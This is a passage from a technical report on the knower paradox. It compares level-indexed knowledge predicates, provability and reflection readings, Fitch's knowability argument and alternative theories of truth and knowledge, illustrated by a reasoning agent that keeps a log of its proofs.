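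De Vos and colleagues define Anderson's languages differently than he does, and which design he used depends on the definition. In their version, Lᵢ₊₁ gains the formula Kᵢ₊₁(φ) only for sentences φ of Lᵢ. Taken literally, this is the strict grammar, and K₀(⌜φ⌝) → φ is not a formula if φ contains K₅. Yet they include it among the axioms of T₀. Anderson's own definition, which they quote in a footnote, is that Lᵢ is the full language without the predicates whose subscripts are greater than i. This limits which predicates a language contains but not what they apply to. His interpretation also lets Kᵢ hold of codes of sentences from any level. His hierarchy therefore belongs with McCarthy's axioms, not with the strict design.

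Anderson also indexes the derivability relation. Poggiolesi remarks that Anderson gives little argument for this, though Grim cites him as giving a reason. The indices matter because, if K₀ were closed under everything derivable in T₀, including what follows from the factivity of K₀, an agent that knew even one tautology at level 0 would also know ¬D₀ there, as Barnes observed of the single K. The contradiction would then return. McCarthy's single derivability relation avoids this if it means derivability in arithmetic alone. A designer who wants stronger closure can close Kₙ₊₁, but not Kₙ, under the factivity of Kₙ.

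### The derivation with indices

We can run the paradox again in the McCarthy and Anderson design. Let Dₙ be equivalent to Kₙ(⌜¬Dₙ⌝), and let Fₙ be the claim that Kₙ is factive for ¬Dₙ.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dₙ ↔ Kₙ(⌜¬Dₙ⌝) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | Kₙ(⌜¬Dₙ⌝) → ¬Dₙ | this is Fₙ, factivity at level n |
| 3 | ¬Dₙ | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | PA proves Fₙ → ¬Dₙ | lines 1 to 3, with Fₙ as an assumption |
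| 5 | Kₙ₊₁(⌜Fₙ⌝) | the agent knows Fₙ at level n + 1 |
| 6 | Kₙ₊₁(⌜¬Dₙ⌝) | lines 4 and 5, by closure at level n + 1 |
| 7 | Dₙ | does not follow |

Line 6 was K(⌜¬D⌝) when there was a single K, and line 1 turned it into D. With indices, line 1 would need Kₙ(⌜¬Dₙ⌝), but line 6 gives only Kₙ₊₁(⌜¬Dₙ⌝). De Vos and colleagues also find that the derivation fails at this step.

The first six lines remain valid. By line 3, ¬Dₙ is true. Line 1 then implies that Kₙ(⌜¬Dₙ⌝) is false, so the agent does not know ¬Dₙ at level n. By line 6, it does know ¬Dₙ at level n + 1. Since PA proves that ¬Dₙ is equivalent to ¬Kₙ(⌜¬Dₙ⌝), by closure the agent also knows at level n + 1 that it did not know ¬Dₙ at level n. For example, the agent at level 1 can correctly write "at level 0 I did not know ¬D₀" in its log.

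Level n + 1 has its own knower sentence, Dₙ₊₁, whose negation likewise cannot be known at that level, so every level has this gap.

A designer can still bring the contradiction back by adding certain principles. One is Kₙ(⌜Fₙ⌝), which lets the agent know its own factivity at the same level. Another is Kₙ₊₁(⌜p⌝) → Kₙ(⌜p⌝), which passes knowledge down a level, so line 6 yields what line 1 requires. The converse, Kₙ(⌜p⌝) → Kₙ₊₁(⌜p⌝), does not bring the contradiction back, and most designers will want it because it lets the agent keep what it knew.

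Knowledge of factivity can also be weakened without levels. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* shows that dropping the schema altogether is one possible resolution of the paradox, whereas Anderson's axiom keeps the schema but places it one index higher.

The truth reading that worked for the strict design fails here. If K₀ held of every true sentence in the full language, it would hold of ¬D₀, which is true, and then D₀ would be true too. So no level's knowledge predicate can hold of every true sentence in this design. A consistency proof needs a reading on which each predicate holds only of true sentences, but not of all of them.

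### Reading the levels as provability

McCarthy guessed that such a proof might come from reading Kₙ as provability in the nth strengthening of arithmetic. The logician Solomon Feferman had studied series of such strengthenings. McCarthy's suggestion does lead to a proof, and a short one.

Let T₀ be PA. Let Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ together with the reflection principle for Tₙ, which contributes one axiom for each sentence p of arithmetic:

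Provₙ(⌜p⌝) → p,

where Provₙ(⌜p⌝) is the arithmetical formula for "Tₙ proves p". Now read Kₙ(⌜p⌝) as an abbreviation of Provₙ(⌜p⌝). The K's are not new symbols on this reading. A sentence about what the agent knows at level 3 is a very long sentence about numbers, and its code is the code of the sentence written out in full.

The proof assumes that PA, and so T₀, is sound, and shows by induction that every Tₙ is sound. Suppose Tₙ is sound. Each axiom that Tₙ₊₁ adds has the form Provₙ(⌜p⌝) → p. If Tₙ proves p, then p is true, and so is the axiom. If Tₙ does not prove p, the axiom is true because Provₙ(⌜p⌝) is false. Every axiom of Tₙ₊₁ is therefore true, and since deduction preserves truth, so is every theorem.

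The axioms for the levels can now be checked one at a time.

1. Kₙ(⌜p⌝) → p is true because Tₙ proves only truths.
2. Kₙ₊₁(⌜Kₙ(⌜p⌝) → p⌝) states that Tₙ₊₁ proves Kₙ(⌜p⌝) → p. It does, in one line, because that sentence is one of its axioms.
3. Closure holds because Tₙ contains PA. If PA proves p → q and Tₙ proves p, then Tₙ can prove both p and p → q, and so it proves q.

All the axioms are true of the natural numbers, so no contradiction follows from them. The harmless upward principle is also true, because Tₙ₊₁ contains all of Tₙ. The forbidden axiom, Kₙ(⌜Fₙ⌝), is false. If it were true, Tₙ would prove Fₙ and therefore ¬Dₙ. Then Kₙ(⌜¬Dₙ⌝) would be true, and hence so would Dₙ. But Tₙ proves only truths, so ¬Dₙ would also be true, which is a contradiction.

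McCarthy wrote n as an argument of K, so his language can quantify over levels, which subscripts do not allow. The model covers this because a single formula of arithmetic can express "Tₙ proves p" with n as a variable. The sentence "For every n, if the agent knows p at level n, then p" is then true for every p. But the agent does not know all of these sentences at any one level m, because the sentence for 0 = 1 implies that Tₘ is consistent, which Tₘ can't prove.

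Anderson's interpretation is nearly the same. He keeps the K's as new symbols, reads K₀ as provability in Robinson arithmetic and reads each Kᵢ₊₁ as provability in Tᵢ, so his indices are one step ahead of those used here. De Vos and colleagues accept that his theories are consistent, but their argument has a gap. They argue that no theorem of Robinson arithmetic contradicts any of the new factivity axioms, because K₀ does not occur in the language of arithmetic. This only rules out contradictions between two sentences, and three sentences can be inconsistent even if no two of them are, as with p, p → q and ¬q.

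The theories as stated contain only factivity axioms, and they have an easy repair. If no Kᵢ holds of anything, all these axioms are true. But the agent then knows nothing, so the claim that it knows factivity is false. The argument from soundness is better because it makes all the principles true together.

*A Kripkean Approach to Unknowability and Truth* (Horsten 1998) gives a related construction that uses a truth predicate where the T's use reflection. At each new stage, an idealised knower keeps every sentence she knew at the previous one, adds that those sentences are true and that their negations are not, and draws the consequences.

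### Why consistency is not enough at the bottom

The proof assumed that PA is true, not merely consistent. Assuming only consistency would not be enough, because consistency at level 0 does not guarantee consistency at level 1.

Let S₀ be PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, but S₀ is still consistent, because by Gödel's second theorem PA can't refute the axiom. Build S₁ from S₀ as T₁ was built from T₀. S₀ proves that PA proves 0 = 1 and that S₀ contains PA, so it proves that S₀ proves 0 = 1. The reflection principle for S₀ includes the axiom "if S₀ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so S₁ proves 0 = 1.

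An agent built this way could run at level 0 indefinitely without writing down a contradiction. Once its designers let it trust its level 0 knowledge, it would start to prove everything. The problem is the false axiom, not the indices. The axiom was there from the start, and adding the reflection principle made the system inconsistent.

### What the agent knows at level 1

On the provability reading, ¬D₀ is Gödel's sentence again, which PA can't prove. T₁ proves it in the first three lines of the table. PA proves the equivalence in line 1, line 2 is an axiom of T₁, and line 3 follows. Earlier, the agent at stage 1 used Gentzen's principle to reach this sentence, but one instance of reflection is enough.

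Another instance, "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", lets T₁ prove that PA is consistent, but level 1 needs more than this. De Vos and colleagues illustrate increasing levels with the series PA, then PA plus the consistency of PA, then PA plus the consistency of that second theory, and so on. The series is a good analogy, but it is too weak to be a model of Anderson's axioms.

To see why, let p be the sentence "PA is inconsistent". Anderson's axiom requires the agent to know at level 1 that if PA proves p, then p. Suppose the second theory in the series proved this. It also proves ¬p, that PA is consistent, so it would prove that PA does not prove p. But "PA does not prove that PA is inconsistent" is equivalent to the consistency of the second theory, which that theory can't prove. T₁ has the required sentence as an axiom, so it proves that both PA and the second theory are consistent.

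T₁ also proves every modal law that is true of the agent's knowledge at level 0. T₁ is the theory Égré considers under the name PA⁺, which consists of PA and its reflection principle, closed under modus ponens. De Vos and colleagues show that a modal formula is a theorem of GL\*, the logic Poggiolesi favours for an idealised mathematician, if and only if PA⁺ proves all its arithmetical translations. GL\* contains all the modal laws that are true of provability in PA, so the agent can prove all of them at level 1.

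Poggiolesi objects that PA⁺ is puzzling because any arithmetical theory that proves a sentence can also prove that it has done so, yet PA⁺ is supposed to lack necessitation. Indexing the knowledge predicates removes the puzzle. If T₁ proves p, it also proves K₁(⌜p⌝), but it need not prove K₀(⌜p⌝), because PA may be unable to prove p. The box in GL\* stands for K₀, so the necessitation rule that PA⁺ lacks is the step from a proof of p in T₁ to K₀(⌜p⌝).

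### Proving ignorance

McCarthy wanted levels mainly so that a program could prove that someone does not know something. He knew that any proof of ignorance is also a proof of consistency, which is the obstacle the stage 0 agent met. His example comes from a puzzle in which Mr. P hears the product of two whole numbers from 2 to 99 and Mr. S hears their sum. Mr. P begins by saying that he doesn't know the numbers.

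The numbers are 4 and 13, so Mr. P knows that the product is 52, which could also be 2 × 26. McCarthy's note argues that Mr. P doesn't know that the numbers are 2 and 26. Suppose he could prove from a × b = 52 that a = 2 and b = 26. The proof would use nothing else about a and b, so it would work for any two numbers with that product. It would then show that 4 = 2 when applied to 4 and 13, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. The same reasoning shows that he can't prove that the numbers are 4 and 13.

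This argument uses the consistency of arithmetic, so an agent that has only arithmetic can't apply it to itself. McCarthy suggested that Mr. P reason about numbers with PA, and then use the consistency of PA to conclude that he doesn't know the answer. McCarthy also asked, in brackets, why Mr. P shouldn't use the consistency of PA in his first round of reasoning if he accepts it.

The provability model suggests that Mr. P may use the consistency of PA, but that his reasoning about the numbers then belongs to level 1. He has proved only "at level 0 I do not know the numbers". To prove that he doesn't know them at level 1 either, he needs the consistency of T₁, which he can prove at level 2. He always proves a statement of ignorance at a higher level than the one it describes. A line in the log such as "at level 0 I do not know q" can therefore be a theorem at level 1, although the agent could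 never have proved it at level 0.

### Poggiolesi's objection to Anderson

Anderson started from a man called James rather than from a series of theories. Suppose that a program could list every sentence James knows in a certain extension of the language of arithmetic, and that we add these sentences to Robinson arithmetic. Everything James knows is true, so the resulting theory is sound. It can't prove its Gödel sentence G, so G is true. James doesn't know G, since otherwise the theory would contain it. But anyone who follows this argument, including James, would then know G, so it seems that his knowledge before the argument must be at a different level from his knowledge after it.

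Poggiolesi argues that this reasoning confuses two notions of proof. A syntactic proof is a finite sequence of formulas in a given formal system. An absolute proof, a notion she takes from John Myhill, is correct reasoning that need not belong to that system. For example, people who use PA and can state its axioms and rules are committed to the view that these do not lead to falsehoods. They can therefore conclude that PA does not prove 0 = 1, even though this conclusion is not provable in PA. According to Poggiolesi, Anderson bases James's knowledge on syntactic proof at first and then lets him learn G by an absolute proof. She sees no reason for the change and concludes that Anderson has no single clear notion of knowledge.

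De Vos and colleagues accept that there are two notions but do not think this counts against Anderson. They take the different ways people can gain knowledge as support for having more than one level.

The levels are consistent whichever side of this dispute is right. In the provability model, every level uses syntactic proof, though the axioms change from level 0 to level 1. The proof of ¬D₀ in T₁ is a short sequence of formulas, and a program can check it as easily as a proof in PA. Poggiolesi is right that James can't prove G in the system he started with, but she goes too far when she infers that nobody who knows by syntactic proof could ever know G. A stronger formal system can prove G.

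Her objection bears on whether James is entitled to the new axioms. Anderson's argument relies on the premise that everything James knows is true. To repeat the argument himself, James needs this premise about himself, which is what K₁(⌜K₀(⌜p⌝) → p⌝) gives him. So the story of James can't justify that axiom without assuming something like it. Myhill's remark about commitment may offer a justification, since the reflection principle can be seen as stating what James already accepted when he used PA. The consistency proof shows that if arithmetic is true, an agent that adopts the new axioms will not contradict itself, whatever its reason for adopting them.

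## Deciding whether levels are worth their cost

Levels prevent the contradiction by stopping the agent from making statements about all its knowledge at once. An agent that only looks up old theorems loses almost nothing by this, but an agent loses more if it has to vouch for its entire log, or for other agents that also vouch for it.

### What an agent with levels cannot report

Suppose the agent has reached level 5, and its designers want its log to include the line "everything I have ever reported is true". The factivity axioms do not express this, because each covers only one sentence. The agent could instead write "K₅ holds of every line in my log". But in the strict design, K₅ holds only of sentences whose indices are below 5, and the new line contains K₅, so the line becomes false as soon as the agent adds it to the log. Using K₆ fails for the same reason, because the new line would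 then contain K₆. The agent can vouch for all its earlier lines, but not for the line in which it does so.

McCarthy and Anderson's design does better here. On the provability reading, the agent can correctly write "I know every line in this log at level 5, including this one". Call this sentence E, and suppose that T₅ proves all the other lines. T₅ can verify those proofs, so it proves that if T₅ proves E, then E. By Löb's theorem, T₅ therefore proves E. But to infer from E that the lines are true, the agent needs the factivity of K₅, which it does not know until level 6.

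The agent may also want to report that it does not know Goldbach's conjecture at any level. With subscripts it would have to write "not at level 0", "not at level 1" and so on forever, but in McCarthy's notation it can quantify over levels. Let K⁺(x) mean "there is an n such that the agent knows x at level n". The report is then ¬K⁺(⌜p⌝), where p is the conjecture.

K⁺ is again a single knowledge predicate, so the diagonal lemma gives it a knower sentence, D⁺ ↔ K⁺(⌜¬D⁺⌝). ¬D⁺ is therefore equivalent to the statement that ¬D⁺ is known at no level. If every level is factive, then so is K⁺, and the designer can prove ¬D⁺ as before. Suppose the agent also knew, at some level m, that K⁺ is factive for ¬D⁺. By closure it would know ¬D⁺ at level m, which would make D⁺ true and contradict the designer's proof. So the three principles that were inconsistent for K are also inconsistent for K⁺.

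The designer can add a level ω above all the finite levels, where the agent knows that every finite level is factive. The agent then knows ¬D⁺ at level ω, but "at any level" now has to include ω, and a new knower sentence appears. Grim takes the paradox as an argument against any notion of all truth or omniscience.

Mutual reports are a problem even without quantification over levels. Suppose two agents, a prover and a checker, review each other's logs. The prover writes "every line in the checker's log is known", and the checker writes the same about the prover's log. In the strict design, the prover's index i must be higher than every index in the checker's log, including the index j in the checker's report. For the same reason, j must be higher than i, and no two numbers satisfy both conditions.

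Saul Kripke raised this difficulty for truth in 1975. In his example, John Dean asserts that everything Richard Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. Such statements often have an obvious truth value. If Dean has said one true thing about Watergate, Nixon's statement is false, regardless of Dean's statement about Nixon. Likewise, if the checker's log contains "0 = 1", the prover's report is false, so it seems wrong for a theory to leave the report without an index.

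McCarthy and Anderson's design permits both reports, because its predicates cover every sentence. But the two agents cannot each know that the other's knowledge is factive. If they did, then on the provability reading, each agent's theory would prove the reflection principle for the other's. The checker's theory would then prove that the prover's theory is consistent. The prover's theory would prove that this proof exists and, by reflection, prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent theory.

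### Letting context choose the level

Tyler Burge replied, for truth in 1979 and for knowledge in 1984, that speakers do not have to choose an index. He treats "true" and "know" as words like "now", whose reference changes with context. When someone says "everything I have reported is true", the context supplies an index high enough to cover the earlier reports.

This explains well why the knower paradox is so persuasive. A person who proves ¬D and then remarks "so I do know it" has changed the context. "Know" now has a higher index than it had in D, so the remark is true and contradicts nothing. The remark corresponds to line 6 of the derivation with indices.

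In Kripke's example, Burge gives both statements the same index, since nothing favours one speaker over the other. Each statement then covers everything the other man said about Watergate except the other statement. Burge treats general claims such as "whatever anyone knows is true" as schematic, meaning that they have no fixed index and one can assert them for any index. But a schema has no ordinary negation. The agent may want to admit that not everything it has reported is true, without claiming that there is an error at every level. To do so, it must say that there is an error at some level, which quantifies over levels after all.

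A program also has only the context its designers define. The stage number on each line of the log already provides a simple context, and the designers can use it to set the index of "know". Reviews of other logs need a further rule. If the rule is "use one more than the highest index in the log under review", the prover and the checker will keep raising their indices as they review each other's logs. If the rule gives both the same index, the indices stop rising, but neither review covers the other.

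### Why there should be more than two levels

In *The Paradox of the Knower revisited*, Dean and Kurokawa connect the paradox with reflection principles for arithmetic. They conclude that the paradox can motivate a distinction between levels of knowledge, but argue that it gives no reason to accept a uniform hierarchy of the kind Anderson proposed.

Splitting K into K₀ and K₁ is enough to stop the derivation. A third level is necessary only if the agent must also know that K₁ is factive. The paradox doesn't imply that the agent must know this, or that level 2 must be related to level 1 as level 1 is to level 0.

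De Vos and colleagues point out that Anderson rejects the same premise as Dean and Kurokawa, that there is exactly one knowledge predicate, but that the two proposals use very different numbers of predicates. They suggest that anyone who replaces a premise should give a reason for the new one, as well as for rejecting the old one.

The log provides such a reason. An agent whose designers have strengthened its axioms twice has had three theories, so it is natural to give it three levels. The levels need not be uniform, though. The first upgrade might add the reflection principle for PA, while the second adds an axiom about sets that implies nothing about the factivity of K₁. The designers then have to check whether the agent at level 2 knows that K₁ is factive, rather than assume it because K₂ comes after K₁.

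### Typed knowledge and Fitch's paradox

Some philosophers have used levels to answer a different argument, which Frederic Fitch published in 1963. It concerns the knowability principle, the view that every truth can be known. Fitch's argument turns this into the claim that every truth is known:

1. Suppose that p is true and nobody ever knows it. Then "p, and nobody ever knows p" is also true.
2. By the knowability principle, someone could know this conjunction.
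3. Anyone who knew it would know p and would also know that nobody ever knows p.
4. By factivity, nobody would then know p, which contradicts line 3.

The argument does not use self-reference, so it also works when knowledge is an operator. Rosenblatt (2014), in *The Knowability Argument and the Syntactic Type-Theoretic Approach*, notes that Alonzo Church anticipated an answer based on levels, or types, in an anonymous referee report to Fitch. With types, the unknown truth is "p, and nobody knows p at level n". Someone who knows this at a higher level m knows p at level m but not at level n, which is not a contradiction. In the log, for example, the agent knows at level 1 both that ¬D₀ and that it did not know ¬D₀ at level 0.

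The contradiction returns if knowing p at a higher level implies knowing it at a lower one. Critics of typing, including Timothy Williamson, doubt that there is a good reason to deny this implication. In Tarski's hierarchy, the level depends on what a sentence is about. If p does not mention knowledge, the lowest predicate already covers it, and it is unclear why knowing p should ever require a higher level.

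Alexander Paseau answered that the type of someone's knowledge also depends on how they acquired it. In his example, you know at level 1 that either Giggs or Ronaldo scored the winning penalty in the 2008 Champions League final, and that Ronaldo missed his. I infer that Giggs scored it from the fact that you know these things, so I know it at level 2. Bernard Linsky likewise argued that what people know at a higher level often depends on their other knowledge, so they don't necessarily know it at a lower level.

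The log contains a better example than football. "PA is consistent" is a sentence about numbers and contains no knowledge predicate. On the provability reading, the agent knows it at level 1 but not at level 0. Stjernberg (1997) makes a related point in defence of types. The knower paradox is an independent reason to index knowledge, so using indices against Fitch's argument is less ad hoc than it looks.

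This defence works only if the language cannot quantify over levels. If it can, the unknown truth may be "p, and nobody knows p at any level". Anyone who knew this at level m would know p at level m, but by factivity they would also not know p at level m, which is a contradiction. So if every truth can be known at some level, every truth is known at some level, which is hardly easier to believe than Fitch's original conclusion.

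### A paradox with two predicates

In 2008 Volker Halbach found a more serious difficulty for typed knowledge. The knowability principle involves possibility as well as knowledge, so someone who treats knowledge as a predicate will probably treat necessity as one too. Let □ₘ be necessity at level m, and suppose that the knowledge predicates and the necessity predicates each separately obey the limits of the strict design. Halbach derived a contradiction from these typed axioms and the typed knowability principle. Paseau showed in 2009 that the contradiction follows without the knowability principle if both predicates satisfy factivity and necessitation. Rosenblatt presents the proof as follows.

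| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ↔ □ₘ(⌜¬Kₙ(⌜A⌝)⌝) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | Kₙ(⌜A⌝) → A | factivity of knowledge |
| 3 | A → ¬Kₙ(⌜A⌝) | line 1 and factivity of necessity |
| 4 | ¬Kₙ(⌜A⌝) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □ₘ(⌜¬Kₙ(⌜A⌝)⌝) | line 4 and necessitation for necessity |
| 6 | A | lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | Kₙ(⌜A⌝) | line 6 and necessitation for knowledge |
| 8 | contradiction | lines 4 and 7 |

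The limits fail to stop this derivation because Kₙ does not itself occur in A. A applies □ₘ to the code number of a sentence containing Kₙ, so the axioms for Kₙ cover A. Likewise, □ₘ occurs in ¬Kₙ(⌜A⌝) only inside the code of A, so the axioms for □ₘ cover that sentence. A single series of predicates does not allow this kind of derivation.

Rosenblatt generalises the result to any number of predicates with typed factivity and necessitation. It therefore also applies to the prover and the checker, with □ₘ read as "the prover knows at its level m" and Kₙ as "the checker knows at its level n". If both agents know the theorems of the designer's theory and number their levels independently, the strict design is inconsistent. A designer who has proved the levels consistent for one agent can't assume they will stay consistent when a second agent with its own levels is added.

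The contradiction disappears if all the predicates share one numbering and each covers only sentences built from earlier predicates. Rosenblatt accepts that this works but finds the order arbitrary, because nothing about truth, necessity and knowledge favours putting them in that order rather than the reverse. He also considers a shared index, so that Tₙ, □ₙ and Kₙ all cover only sentences with lower indices, but finds its motivation unclear too. His objection is less convincing for two logs if the prover and the checker use the same clock, because the date of each line is then a natural shared index. However, this prevents them from fully reviewing each other's reports from the same date.

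Paseau also suggested weakening the knowability principle to the claim that each truth is knowable at some level, not necessarily the lowest one that covers it. This blocks Halbach's proof, but the principle now quantifies over levels. Rosenblatt derives another contradiction from a sentence equivalent to "nobody could know this at any level", assuming that factivity and necessitation extend to sentences that quantify over levels. Paseau could refuse to extend them, but the language would then contain sentences that no knowledge predicate covers. Rosenblatt observes that someone who believes every truth is knowable would not want such sentences.

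Rosenblatt prefers to give up knowledge predicates. He makes knowledge an operator and adds a typed truth predicate, so that "x is known" becomes "it is known that x is true". The agent can still generalise over the sentences that the truth predicate covers, and only truth needs levels. Fitch's argument still goes through, which Rosenblatt welcomes because he does not think it is a paradox of self-reference.

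### Keeping a single predicate

Gorbow also adds a truth predicate but keeps knowledge as a predicate, and he types neither. Gorbow (2025), in *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge*, replaces the factivity schema with a single sentence, which he calls veracity: whatever any agent knows is true. In symbols, for every agent a and every sentence x,

K(a, x) → T(x).

His theory, KT, proves this sentence and also proves that every agent knows it. The agent can therefore write "everything I know is true" in its log, without an index, and know that the sentence is true.

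The paradox does not follow, because getting from K(⌜¬D⌝) to ¬D now takes two steps. Veracity leads from K(⌜¬D⌝) to T(⌜¬D⌝), but the conditional T(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D is not available. KT contains FS, a theory of truth by Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard. FS allows the step from a proof of T(⌜p⌝) to p, and from a proof of p to T(⌜p⌝). It proves the corresponding conditionals for many sentences, including all those of pure arithmetic, but not for every sentence. An agent that finds an arithmetical theorem in its log can therefore still conclude that the theorem holds.

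Besides the factivity schema, Gorbow has to give up the plain principle that an agent knows what it knows, K(⌜p⌝) → K(⌜K(⌜p⌝)⌝), because KT is inconsistent with it. He replaces it with a different formulation. KT also inherits ω-inconsistency from FS, which means that for some property, KT proves separately that 0 has it, that 1 has it and so on for every number, but also proves that some number lacks it. Its axioms therefore can't all be true of the ordinary natural numbers under any interpretation of K and T.

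Gorbow's defence uses revision semantics, which starts with any guess about which sentences are true, works out which sentences would be true given that guess, and uses the result as the next guess. Any finite set of KT's axioms holds on the ordinary numbers after enough revisions. Since a proof uses only finitely many axioms, whatever KT proves about numbers alone is true. This is more reassuring for an agent that mainly does arithmetic than for one that generalises about truth itself, because the theory may prove each case of a generalisation and also prove that the generalisation is false. The number of revisions also partly replaces the levels, although the agent does not have to mention it.

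KT has a limit similar to the one on levels. Gorbow includes an axiom that agents know whatever a weaker theory, DCB, proves, and this axiom is itself part of DCB. He cannot replace DCB with KT here, because if KT contained the axiom that agents know whatever KT proves, veracity would let KT prove its own consistency.

Gorbow's main objection to levels is that they cripple definitions of common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of p if everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on. In KT, one can define this with a sentence C that is equivalent to "everyone knows both p and C". Gorbow's objection is correct for the strict design, but he also applies it to Anderson's system, whose axioms he describes as if they covered only sentences from lower levels. In that system, Kₙ also covers sentences that contain Kₙ, so a designer can define common knowledge at level n in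 the same way as in KT.

Jerzak keeps factivity, knowledge of factivity, and closure, but weakens the logic. Sentences in his theory have the value 1, 0 or ½. Ordinary sentences get 1 or 0, and the negation of a sentence with value ½ also has value ½. He builds the truth predicate in stages, starting from sentences that do not mention truth. A sentence such as the liar, whose value depends only on itself, never gets 1 or 0, so its value is ½. He then defines "x is known" as "it is known that x is true", and the knower sentence also gets ½.

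The original derivation now fails at line 4, which inferred ¬D from D → ¬D. Jerzak uses Hartry Field's conditional, which has value 1 if the second part is at least as true as the first. D and ¬D both have value ½, so D → ¬D has value 1 while ¬D has only ½. Proof by contradiction is therefore invalid for such sentences, and so is the rule that proves "if p then q" by assuming p and deriving q. Both rules remain valid where every sentence has value 1 or 0, including in ordinary arithmetic. Closure also changes slightly, because the agent now knows only the consequences that follow in the weaker logic.

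Jerzak thinks this is the better solution for everyday language. A reader who sees the sentence "You don't know the first starred sentence on this page", printed with the page's only star, can tell what it refers to and follow every step of the paradox without any coding. It is hard to deny that this reader knows that knowledge is factive in this case.

Jerzak is less confident about mathematics. To know an instance of factivity there, an agent must know which sentence a certain code number stands for, and that knowledge isn't part of understanding the concept of knowledge. This doubt matters little for the agent with the log, which can decode 2430 at any time. A bigger problem is that the models Jerzak uses to prove his theory consistent contain a knower who knows every truth of arithmetic. No program can list all those truths, so the models don't describe an agent that is a program. He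 leaves open whether other models could describe one.

Jc Beall and Graham Priest change the logic in the opposite direction and accept both D and ¬D. They conclude from the paradox that human knowledge is inconsistent. Santos (2017), in *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability and the Knower Paradox*, defends this treatment of the knower paradox against the main objections but rejects it as a joint solution to the knower and Fitch's paradox. The treatment would be awkward for a designer, because an agent that accepts some contradictions can no longer treat every contradiction in its log as a sign of error.

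Paul Égré proposes reading knowledge as provability and examines three ways of doing so: Skyrms's levels, Anderson's levels and Solovay's GL\*. GL\* has a single K and keeps factivity, but not the agent's knowledge of factivity. Égré remarks that even GL\* contains an implicit hierarchy, because K describes PA while the theory that asserts factivity is stronger than PA. One could say that the agent has one level and its designer has the next.

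### Comparing the solutions

De Vos and colleagues compare Égré's three readings using criteria from Susan Haack's *Philosophy of Logics*. Haack asks that a solution to a paradox provide a consistent theory that shows which premise or rule to reject, and explain, independently of the paradox, what is wrong with that premise or rule. The solution should also be neither so broad that it cripples reasoning we want to keep nor so narrow that it leaves closely related paradoxes unsolved.

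The table's verdicts on Skyrms, Anderson and Solovay come from de Vos and colleagues. They do not judge Gorbow or Jerzak, so the verdicts in the last two rows are this report's own, based on the same criteria.

| Solution | What it gives up | Consistent theory | Independent reason | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyrms's levels | sentences equivalent to claims about their own provability | yes | none so far | too broad |
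| Anderson's levels | knowledge of factivity at the same level | yes | yes, provisionally | right, provisionally |
| Solovay's GL\* | knowledge of factivity, except where PA proves p anyway | yes | none so far | right, provisionally |
| Gorbow's KT | the full factivity schema and plain introspection | yes, but ω-inconsistent | yes, the liar paradox already restricts truth | also covers the liar; may be too broad for reasoning about truth |
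| Jerzak's logic | unrestricted proof by contradiction and conditional proof | yes | stronger for everyday language than for mathematics | also covers the liar; too broad for anyone who wants to prove ¬D |

De Vos and colleagues conclude that Anderson's system is the best of the three so far, but their reasons do not separate it from Solovay's as clearly as the table suggests. In Anderson's favour, they argue that knowledge of factivity fails when knowledge is provability, and they count this as an independent reason to reject knowledge of factivity. In Solovay's case, they say a similar argument supports GL\* as a theory of provability but not directly as a theory of knowledge. If the argument supports Anderson's system, it should support Solovay's too.

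They also infer from a solution's consistency that it is not too narrow. On this test, any solution that meets Haack's first criterion automatically meets part of her third. But a consistent theory may avoid a related paradox only because its language cannot state it. Halbach's contradiction appears when a designer adds a second typed predicate, and a new knower sentence appears when the language can quantify over levels. A better test would add such resources and check whether the solution still works.

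### Choosing for a particular agent

The agent with the log has good reason to use levels. Its axioms change at known dates, it needs to know that its earlier theories were factive, and its log already records the stage of each report. McCarthy and Anderson's design suits it better than the strict design because it lets the agent write about its whole log at its current level. The designer should add only as many levels as the agent has theories, and let the agent quantify over all of them only from a higher level.

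If the axioms never change and only the designer needs to reason about the agent's reliability, GL\* is simpler. The designer can use factivity to draw conclusions from the log, and the agent does not need to know that factivity holds.

A common index is enough for a group of agents that constantly report on one another if they share a clock and can wait until the next date to review each other's latest reports. If they don't share a clock, or if they need to say "everything any of us knows is true" without an index, Gorbow's theory is more practical. The theory is safest when their reports are about arithmetic.

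People do not put indices on their verbs, and they refer to their own sentences without any coding. Burge's account fits them well if they are willing to say that "know" has changed meaning by the end of the argument. Someone who insists that its meaning stayed the same, and that ordinary speakers know knowledge is factive, has more reason to accept Jerzak's weaker logic.

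## Letting a growing agent use its earlier reports

An agent with one level for each of its theories can read the index as a date, so that Kₙ(⌜p⌝) means "the agent knows p by stage n". Suppose at stage 1 the agent needs p, no longer has the proof, and finds the line "stage 0: I know p". In McCarthy and Anderson's design, it can use the line.

### From a line in the log to the sentence

Let the agent be at stage m when it reads the entry "stage n: I know p".

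1. It confirms that the entry comes from stage n, which gives it Kₙ(⌜p⌝).
2. It confirms that it now knows the factivity of Kₙ for this sentence, Kₙ(⌜p⌝) → p. It does if m is greater than n and each stage keeps what the earlier ones knew.
3. It infers p and can enter "stage m: I know p".

For step 1, the agent needs both the line in the file and the premise that the program at stage n logged only what it had proved. This premise is about software and a disk, so it can't be proved in arithmetic, and the designers have to add an axiom for each line. If the program worked properly, these axioms are harmless. On the provability reading, Kₙ(⌜p⌝) is then a true statement that a proof exists, which PA can confirm by checking the proof. The axiom only saves the agent from searching for that proof.

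If a disk fault has changed "7 is prime" to "9 is prime", the same steps lead the agent to contradict arithmetic. The contradiction comes from the false premise introduced at step 1, not from factivity, because the agent never knew at stage 0 that 9 is prime.

The procedure adds no theorems either, since the theory at stage m contains the theory at stage n and could prove p again. It saves time, which matters if the proof took a month to find.

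The stages can form a partial order instead of a single line. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, proves that a family of theories can all be true even though each one asserts the truth of those before it in a partial order. The order must be well-founded, meaning that it has no infinite descending chain, and a program must be able to list it. The proof resembles the soundness proof for the levels. If designers upgrade the stage 0 agent in two different ways, both upgraded agents can use the stage 0 log, but the theorem gives neither a reason to trust the other.

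### A log with three stages

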